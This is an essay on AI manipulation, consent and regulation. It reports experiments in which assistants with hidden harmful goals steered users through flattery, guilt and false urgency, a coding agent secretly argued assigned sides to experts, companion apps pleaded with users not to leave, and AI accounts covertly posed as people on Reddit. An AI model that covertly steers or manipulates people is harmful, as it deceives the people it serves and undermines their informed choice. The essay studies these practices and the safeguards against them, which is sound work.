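Because the purpose can matter this much, telling people that they are dealing with an AI is not enough. Fabian Herweg, who worked on an experiment with biased AI investment advice, makes this point in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), arguing that what matters is the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it.

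### An experiment with hidden goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an assistant has a hidden, harmful goal. They randomly assigned 233 people to get advice from a version of GPT-4o on either purchases or emotional problems. Each person worked through three imaginary situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work.

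Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees. The harmful ways of coping were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. People rated all four options from 1 to 10, chatted with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The researchers told a neutral assistant to act for the user's benefit. They told a manipulative one to steer the user toward a particular harmful option. It would earn 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for any other harmful choice and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same goal as the manipulative one and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. All three had the results of the user's personality test.

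| Change after the chat | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The percentages refer to decisions, three per person. A harmful shift includes moving from one harmful option to another, so 61.4% doesn't mean most people abandoned a good choice. The paper's summary gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The table's figures are more likely to be right, because they add up to 100% with the decisions that didn't change. The gap is large either way, at 33 percentage points in the table and 26.5 in the summary.

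The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people shifted, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of about 40 people. More than four-fifths of the replies from the assistant that had the list used pleasant associations, distraction, justification or charm, and less than 4% used fabricated information. A definition of manipulation limited to lying would therefore miss most of what this assistant did.

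Few people mentioned an ulterior motive. For purchases, 13.2% did so after talking to the manipulative assistant and 28.9% after talking to the one with tactics. For emotional problems, both figures were below 10%. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so more people may have had doubts. Even so, at least three-quarters of people in every group called their assistant helpful.

This is good evidence that a model with a harmful goal can change the choices people say they would make. It is weaker evidence about real decisions, since nobody spent money or had to live with the result. It also cannot isolate the effect of secrecy, because no group used an assistant that openly pushed the harmful option. Secrecy may not help, since in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot that hid its intent sold fewer sponsored books than the one that simply tried to persuade.

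### The car, the feed and the guilt-inducing message

The four accounts disagree most clearly about ordinary systems that steer people's behavior, such as a car that smooths highway traffic without the other drivers' knowledge, a platform that quietly moves hostile political posts down its users' feeds, and a companion app that answers a goodbye by pleading that it needs the user.

| Account | Smoothing car | Reordered feed | Guilt-inducing message |
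|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, unless a hidden purpose is enough | Yes | No, unless a hidden profit motive is enough |
| Faulty mental state | No | Depends on whether users' new impression is less accurate | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted |
| Carelessness about reasons | Arguable | Yes, if the platform keeps whatever order works | Yes, if the operator keeps whatever reply works |
| Pressure short of coercion | Yes, if drivers can change lanes | No | Yes |

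The driver behind the smoothing car is right that the car ahead is slow, and she has good reason to slow down too. In Rudinow's best-known example, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal, and a police officer believes him and takes him there. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but she has to admit him anyway under hospital rules. The driver is like the psychiatrist, because the car changes her situation without distorting her thinking.

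Some philosophers would call this manipulation, while Claudia Mills prefers to keep the word for influence on a person's mind. Her usage seems to fit the car better, because a slow truck puts the same pressure on the driver behind it and people don't call that manipulation. In a single lane, where the driver cannot pass, the car comes closer to coercion. The more serious complaint is about consent, since nobody asked the drivers.

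A platform has to show posts in some order, but it is still responsible for its reasons for choosing a particular one. The encyclopedia makes the same point about nudges, which are also defended as unavoidable. Passengers in a crowded subway carriage cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

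On Noggle's account, whether a change to a feed is manipulative also depends on how hostile the other party really is. If the feed has made opponents look more hostile than they are, moving hostile posts down corrects a false impression, and moving them up makes it worse. If opponents really are that hostile, moving those posts down misleads people. Both changes count the same under the hidden-influence account. This makes it easier to apply, because nobody has to settle a political argument first, but it doesn't distinguish corrections from distortions.

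The companion app's plea is the clearest case of manipulation among the three, and it is manipulation on every account except strict hidden influence. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, guilt did not explain why people stayed, but the plea can still be manipulation on Noggle's account because his definition covers attempts. The pressure account fits what happened better, since many people replied out of politeness.

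The plea also counts against the claim, made by Carroll and colleagues in a 2023 paper, that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is either persuaded, if they agree to it, or coerced, if they don't. A user who recognises the plea, resents it and answers anyway has not agreed to the influence, and she was not coerced either, because she could have closed the app.

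Anne Barnhill argues that in much of applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. The designer of Maya's app could have it run a similar check before accepting 10,000 steps as her new goal. The app could check whether it had told her that it was encouraging longer walks, whether all its messages were true, and whether they had made her feel bad for refusing. If the messages had shamed her into the change, the app should keep the old goal until she has had some time without them and can choose again.

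## Consent, and who can give it

If Maya's exercise coach had asked on the first day whether it could shame her into walking, and she had said yes, its messages would be harder to object to. People often accept this kind of pressure from sports trainers. But consent covers only the person who gives it, and only what that person agreed to.

An operator can ask people beforehand, let them leave at any time, or ask afterwards whether they approve. If it cannot ask them one by one, it can seek approval from a public body that acts for them.

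### Before, during and afterwards

To give informed consent, Maya has to know who runs the coach, what it is designed to change and how. She also has to be able to refuse without losing something she needs. Explaining the methods in advance is difficult if the coach learns, because the operator may not know when Maya signs up that it will start shaming her in its third week. The operator could ask her to approve a list of methods and restrict the coach to that list. If she only agrees to "personalised encouragement", she has accepted almost any method, and nobody can tell which ones she had in mind.

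A right to opt out at any time lets people judge a system by experience. It works only if they know the system is steering them, and leaving may not undo the effects it has already had. Gauthier and colleagues found that people on X who switched off the algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to. Low opt-out rates are also poor evidence of agreement, since many people never change a default.

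People who approve of a change afterwards know what they are approving. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes someone deciding whether to become a parent, who expects that having a child will change their values. It is unclear whether the old values or the new ones should guide the choice. Asking parents afterwards seems reasonable, but Bob, in the formal model of changing preferences, also approves of conspiracy theories once he believes them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) therefore distinguishes satisfying a preference a system has induced from honouring a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. A satisfied user may give the same answer on a questionnaire in either case.

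In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, some assistants had a hidden, harmful goal. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that when the advice was about imaginary emotional problems, 86.5% of participants who used one of the manipulative assistants called it helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one.

An operator can partly correct for this by surveying people who have not used the system as well. Suppose 80% of the coach's users are glad of their new goals after three months, but only 35% of people on the waiting list, after reading an accurate description of the same change, say they would want it. The gap may exist because users learned something by walking, or because the coach taught them to approve. An operator that surveys only its users would miss this gap.

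Regret is a useful warning sign that an AI system may have distorted someone's values, but it isn't conclusive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can disempower people, excludes several things from its definition of value distortion, including helping a person express values they already held, correcting a factual mistake behind a moral view, and regret about an action that merely turned out badly. If Maya hurts her knee and wishes she had walked less, that alone is not evidence that the coach distorted her values. A lack of regret proves little either, because a person whose values have changed completely may feel none.

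### The driver behind the smoothing car

These three forms of permission barely apply to the driver behind a traffic-smoothing car. The operator cannot ask her beforehand, because it doesn't know who will be there. She can opt out by changing lanes, but only if she knows the car is smoothing traffic and has a lane to move into. If 4% of cars smooth traffic and they are spread at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 25 cars ahead of her is doing so, and the chance is the same in the next lane. She cannot give approval afterwards either, because she never learns what happened.

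One response is that a driver behind a traffic-smoothing car doesn't need to consent. Everyone who drives affects the people behind them, and nobody has a right to make the car in front go at a particular speed. A cautious driver who leaves a long gap doesn't ask for permission. The smoothing car does much the same thing, and in simulation it delayed the average driver by only a few seconds. People who use a busy road accept this kind of influence from others and have it on others themselves.

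The argument against this is that drivers accept such influence only as a side effect of other people's journeys. The smoothing car is meant to change the traffic, whereas a cautious driver isn't trying to change how anyone else drives. The influence is also less mutual, because a company that controls thousands of cars can shape traffic on a whole road, and the driver behind has no comparable influence over the company. And if she has no other way to get to work, driving there hardly counts as accepting it.

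The first argument is stronger for a single car that stays within the normal range of speeds and gaps. It does not cover a car that makes people unsure whether it will hit them, which drivers would not tolerate from each other. It also gets weaker as the fleet grows, because an operator that sets the pace for a whole highway is doing a job people usually leave to a highway authority.

A highway authority can approve such a fleet on everyone's behalf, just as it sets speed limits and times traffic lights. Public bodies also shape what people want. *Constructive Alignment* cites schools that cultivate tolerance and health campaigns against smoking, both of which treat some preferences as legitimate targets for change.

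This approval can stand in for consent only if the body giving it has legal power over the matter and good information about who gains and who loses, and if the people affected can find out about the trial and complain. A notice beside the highway and a published end date for the trial would help them do so. Even then, a majority can approve something that mostly burdens a minority, and some drivers on an interstate highway cannot vote in the state that runs it.

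### The publicity test and "as judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges in their 2008 book *Nudge*, adapted a test from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Applied to companies, the test rules out some of the worst cases. A company would probably be unwilling to tell the public that the characters in its companion app plead with lonely users to keep them for another half a minute. A highway authority could easily defend a policy of smoothing traffic.

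But the test depends on the operator's sense of shame, and a casino may defend its slot machines openly. It is also unclear how much the operator has to defend. A platform might readily say that it ranks posts to keep people interested, but not that it shows a particular user posts about her ex-husband's new family because they keep her scrolling. The test is much stricter if the operator must defend the method as one person experiences it.

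Thaler and Sunstein's other standard is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A satnav is an easy case, because the driver has already chosen the destination. In a 2018 article, Sunstein distinguished such cases from those where people want help with self-control and those where the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. He conceded that in the last group, the standard may allow several different nudges without settling which to use. Maya's original target of 6,000 steps is a case of self-control, but her new target of 10,000 may belong in the last group.

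The economist Robert Sugden objects that the standard assumes people's mistakes hide settled preferences, which a well-informed planner could uncover. Someone who orders cake and says she would like to lose weight may want both things, and her answer may change depending on when and how she is asked. She may not regard the cake as a failure of self-control. A planner who treats the wish to lose weight as her real preference is choosing between the two for her.

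The standard also works poorly for groups. If a default leaves 80 people better off by their own judgement and 20 worse off, the standard does not settle whether to use it.

### Legitimate changes in what people value

In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays, Nora Ammann argues that AI designers have to avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values without blocking legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change comes about. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, she calls a change illegitimate if something seriously impairs the person's ability to direct it and correct its course. This test doesn't depend on the operator's candour or on the person's final judgment of the change.

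Her examples are people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens closely until he enjoys the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Only Daniel could have stopped or changed direction whenever he liked. Finley, whose recommender keeps suggesting jazz videos, falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to change, and the platform's commercial interests influenced which videos came next.

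Ammann worries that future assistants will make people simpler. An assistant that has to guess what someone wants for dinner could improve its record by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. According to a reply published with the essay, however, most recommenders look only one step ahead and do not plan to make anyone predictable. Clickbait, for instance, may win a click now and make the person harder to predict later.

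Unlike approval afterwards, this account gives an operator something to check while the change is under way. Maya's coach could show her how her goal has moved, let her pause the messages for a fortnight and offer to restore the old target. But some good changes are hard to reverse. People can't undo becoming parents, yet few consider the values they gain from it illegitimate. Children don't direct much of their own education either. The ability to change course is therefore a good sign of legitimacy, but it can't be the whole definition.

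### Boosts

A boost teaches people a skill that helps them make their own choices. *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, contrasts boosts with nudges. A surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate to get a yes is nudging the patient. Teaching the patient to turn every survival rate into a death rate, and to look at both, is a boost.

Another boost is to teach people to replace percentages with counts. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. Only 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%, though many people who saw only the percentages would guess that a positive result means they are probably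 ill. Anyone who learns this method can use it on tests the teacher never mentioned.

Boosts are easier to reconcile with consent because they need the person's cooperation. A pupil who does not want the skill can ignore the lesson, and one who learns it can use it against the teacher. These features also limit boosts. Learning takes time and interest, a company that earns money from impulse purchases has little reason to teach restraint, and teaching one driver will not remove a traffic wave.

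*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes something similar for assistants. It contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience, with Socratic questioning, which leaves people's views their own. This is a promising model, but the assistant still chooses the questions, and a series of well-chosen ones can lead a person to almost any conclusion.

### Whether experts notice

People can consent to steering, or leave, only if they know about it. Professionals might seem well placed to notice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* on 50 analysts experienced in causal inference (working out from data what caused what).

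Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it. Along the way, they made four choices that each had two defensible answers, such as whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight.

Separate coin flips decided which answer the agent would favour each time and which final recommendation it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, leave the data unchanged and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other side.

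| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Analytical choices that matched the agent's side (50% by chance) | 86% |
| Switches when the agent contradicted a view the analyst already held | 60% |
| Analysts who repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices | 77% |
| Analysts who mentioned the agent in any explanation | 15% |
| Analysts who rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's | 52% |

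The 86% is less alarming than it looks, because many analysts probably had no view to give up. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent stated its side first in 77% of the choices. It is reasonable to take a colleague's suggestion when both options are good. The 60% is better evidence that the agent overrode the analysts' own judgement, but it probably rests on few cases. If the agent spoke first on 77% of 200 choices, the analysts could have spoken first on only about 46, and a coin flip would have set the agent against them in roughly half of those.

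The 15% figure also does not prove that the other 85% were unaware of the agent's influence, because someone who has to justify a statistical method may give reasons for it without saying where those reasons came from. But they did not know how arbitrary the influence was. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected the coin flips.

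The side the agent took on the final recommendation shifted it by about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The four earlier choices seem to have mattered more. Using only the coin flips for those choices, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an expert who carefully reviews only the final recommendation may be checking too late.

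The study had only one task, with invented data and a subject that was new to the analysts. People who knew farming well might have resisted more. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 analysts had started.

No analyst made a mistake by following the agent, since both answers were defensible. The risk appears when thousands of people use the same agent. Cornelißen notes that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Nobody had decided that it should favour them, so perhaps no operator knows there is anything to ask consent for.

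Experts also fail to notice simpler influences. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups about equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

### Whether telling people weakens the influence

If people don't notice steering, an operator can tell them. Telling people about a nudge doesn't always stop it working, though critics of nudges have often assumed it would. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in hypothetical instructions for their medical care at the end of life. The form had a default answer, and the researchers told people about it either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to revise. The default still affected what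 people chose. *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, found much the same for a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions. Telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference to its effect.

An honest operator can tell people about a default and still influence their choices with it, but this also means that disclosure may not protect them. A person with no firm view about a medical treatment may learn that a form's default is influencing her choice and still have no reason to choose differently.

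Disclosure can backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites research in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A patient who learns that her surgeon earns a fee for each operation may agree to surgery partly to avoid seeming to accuse him of bias.

The DISARM researchers built a display that is much more specific than a general warning. After a chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative and labels the earlier replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. The user can open any labelled reply to see the suspect phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

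The researchers tested the display on 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who wanted help with money toward risky decisions. On a 100-point scale, people without the display moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot promoted. Those with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%.

That is a large effect, but people's trust in the chatbot fell more than their intention to act on its advice did. They still cooperated in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Because no group saw the labels on an honest chatbot, the experiment cannot show whether people resisted manipulation in particular or discounted anything with a warning.

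The greater obstacle is that the labels came from the chatbot itself, which planned each tactic before writing its reply. An operator with something to hide would not share that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an automated classifier agreed with them little more than chance. The display therefore works best when the operator is willing to share the chatbot's plans.

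### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts without telling anyone. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* notes that people on the team reviewed the comments before posting them. Even so, 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

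Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder counted 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about one for every 13.

When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers replied that they had ethics approval, that they were studying the dangers of persuasive AI, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. This defence has some merit, because people who know that they are arguing with a machine may behave differently, and paid volunteers may not care much about the topic. Researchers have few other ways to find out how covert AI accounts would fare on a real forum.

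The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion using data from the same forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). That method avoids the deception, but it cannot show how people react to an AI account in a live argument. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which supports public-interest experiments on platforms, also called the Reddit experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

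The forum's users had agreed to have their views challenged by people, under rules that banned undisclosed AI. They did not know about the experiment, so they could not opt out. The deltas they awarded are weak evidence of approval after the fact, since a user who gave one to a supposed trauma counsellor was responding partly to who seemed to be making the argument.

The university's ethics approval is the closest thing here to authorisation by a public body. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. The researchers then decided not to publish their results. The ethics committee could judge whether the study's risks were acceptable, but the users of r/ChangeMyView had no say in who sat on it. Unlike the drivers on a highway, these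 users had moderators whom the researchers could have asked first.

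## What the law forbids and requires

People who never agreed to be influenced may still have some legal protection. How much depends mostly on how badly the influence harms them and whether they are a customer. The European Union (EU) has some of the broadest rules. Its AI Act bans the most harmful manipulation by AI systems, whoever the target is, and other EU laws cover online platforms and sellers.

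### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids companies to sell, supply or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
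- The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads each condition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

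A subliminal technique, such as an image that flashes too briefly to notice, works without the person's awareness. A purposefully manipulative technique might use background sound to make people anxious enough to act against their interests. The ban applies even if people notice such a technique, because they may still be unable to resist it. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam uses a deceptive technique.

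Manipulation can be prohibited even if nobody intended it. The Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because human raters reward them. But it exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It treats a chatbot's accidental false statements similarly, at least where the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

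The condition about distorted behaviour compares people's decisions with those they would otherwise have made. Good arguments also change decisions, so this comparison is not enough to identify manipulation. The influence must also substantially reduce people's ability to decide for themselves. To decide for themselves, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. The analysts who worked with Anthropic's secretly instructed coding agent did not understand how it might affect their behaviour, but the experiment did them no significant harm.

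Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would respond, but they can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. This exception would matter for a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged harmful plans in only 2% of users and would have given the average user no cause for complaint.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually do not count as significant. The table pairs some of the Commission's examples. The systems on the left are unlawful only if they meet every condition.

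| Likely to be unlawful | Likely to be lawful |
|---|---|
| A companion app makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour | A companion app seems human and keeps users engaged without fostering unhealthy attachment |
| A wellbeing chatbot pushes users into excessive exercise without rest or water | A therapy chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking |
| A chatbot sells fraudulent products and causes large losses | A training program tricks staff with fake phishing messages |

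Whether such a system is lawful depends heavily on the outcome. The stop-smoking chatbot uses a subliminal method, but the Commission considers the discomfort temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. By contrast, what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm would count against the chatbot whatever the outcome. Maya's exercise coach would probably be lawful if its shaming messages made her mildly anxious, but it could break the law if they foreseeably made her seriously ill, even if its developer only wanted her to take more steps.

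### Which vulnerabilities count

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. The ban still requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because people in these groups may already find such decisions harder. The Commission's examples include a toy that gives children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and an algorithm that aims ads for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money.

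Debt, temporary unemployment and migration status can count as a specific economic or social situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. If a companion app exploits an adult's loneliness, that person therefore has to rely on the general ban on manipulation. So do people who are merely gullible, like some of the simulated users in Williams's experiment.

### What applies in December 2026

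The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left both manipulation bans in place. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, subject to limits on when a provider is responsible.

The amendments postponed most duties, such as risk management and human oversight, for "high-risk" AI systems. Those duties will now apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The summary "the AI Act was delayed" is therefore misleading, as *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, points out.

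The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and on AI within the largest online platforms. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a companion app that a small company builds on someone else's model.

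Since August 2026, providers have also had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The amendments gave providers of older systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that this delay did not apply to chatbots. A charity's assistant that messages strangers therefore has to identify itself as an AI, though this duty does not require it to explain how it is trying to persuade them.

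### Manipulation in the Code of Practice

The makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is.

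The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. This covers a model that slightly shifts millions of people's opinions without seriously harming any of them, a danger that the AI Act's bans handle poorly.

But the Code applies only to the developers of the largest models, and the system's operator may be someone else. The Code would not cover a campaign that trained a small open model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

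### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely, whether or not they cause significant harm. The ban does not apply to practices already covered by consumer or data protection law.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine what their recommenders show, and any options users have for changing them. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict their interests or behaviour. Platforms do not have to make this feed the default, and users who choose it still follow any accounts that the algorithm had already led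 them to follow.

The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, civic debate, children and mental health. This duty fits the small effects found in feed experiments better than the AI Act does. A 2-degree change in feelings toward another party doesn't significantly harm any one user, but a platform can't dismiss it on those grounds if it affects a whole electorate. However, the platform makes the first assessment, and regulators and outside auditors then have to judge whether it missed anything.

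Enforcement has so far been clearest for visible design choices. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue "verified" badge misled users about whether anyone had checked an account holder's identity. The fine also covered X's advertising records and researchers' access to data. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, citing its infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender. That finding is not final, and TikTok has a chance to respond.

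In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make it easier for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to choose a feed without profiling, and to stop switching them back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. The ruling doesn't determine how the profiled feed should rank posts expressing political anger or any other content.

### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

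EU consumer law, mainly the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, has a lower threshold than the AI Act. A misleading or aggressive practice can be unlawful if it is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading if the seller presents it deceptively. A shop using the chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored books would probably break consumer law, even though buying an unsuitable book is not a significant harm.

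Consumer law might also cover a companion app that pleads with users not to leave. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. An authority would still have to show that the plea was misleading or put undue pressure on users.

The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to deal more directly with addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law, so it gives nobody new rights in December 2026.

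### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) power over unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

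The FTC can use these rules, and more specific ones, against manipulative design. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The same month, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for harm to children. The orders did not include a finding that the companies had broken the law.

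The FTC's power concerns commerce, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot that argues for a political candidate. It also generally does not extend to non-profits, which would leave out most charities that run their own fundraising assistants.

Some states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours during it, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

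California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. When operators know a user is a child, they must also remind the child to take a break every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version of the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged. A chatbot that begs an adult not to leave can therefore comply with the main disclosure and safety duties.

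### China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require operators to let users switch off either recommendations based on their personal characteristics or all algorithmic recommendations. This requirement is not limited to the largest platforms, unlike the DSA's rule on feeds without profiling. China's rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

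In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. Under the draft, providers may not set "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions, or design a service to replace social contact or create dependence. They must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a person must take over the conversation if a user clearly talks about suicide.

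The draft also requires providers of emotional companions to offer an easy exit and forbids them to obstruct users who want to leave. This rule comes closest to addressing the tactics De Freitas and colleagues found, because it restricts attempts to keep people talking without requiring proof that staying longer harmed them. Regulators can change the draft before adopting it, so it is better evidence of their aims than of companies' final duties. Chinese regulation of these services also controls political content, which makes it an awkward model for countries that protect speech more strongly.

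### Users, bystanders and the gaps between rules

Most of these laws protect people who use a service or buy something. Fewer protect people whom somebody else's system affects.

| Rules | Protection for users | Protection for bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's manipulation bans | Against significant harm | The same |
| AI Act's chatbot disclosure rule | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot interacts with them |
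| Digital Services Act | Choice and information on platforms | Mainly through the duty to reduce systemic risks |
| EU consumer law and the FTC Act | As consumers | Only when a business practice affects them as consumers |
| California and New York companion laws | Yes | Very little |
| China's draft on human-like AI | Yes | Very little |

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to an authority, even if they haven't used the system. But people are unlikely to complain about a system they don't know about.

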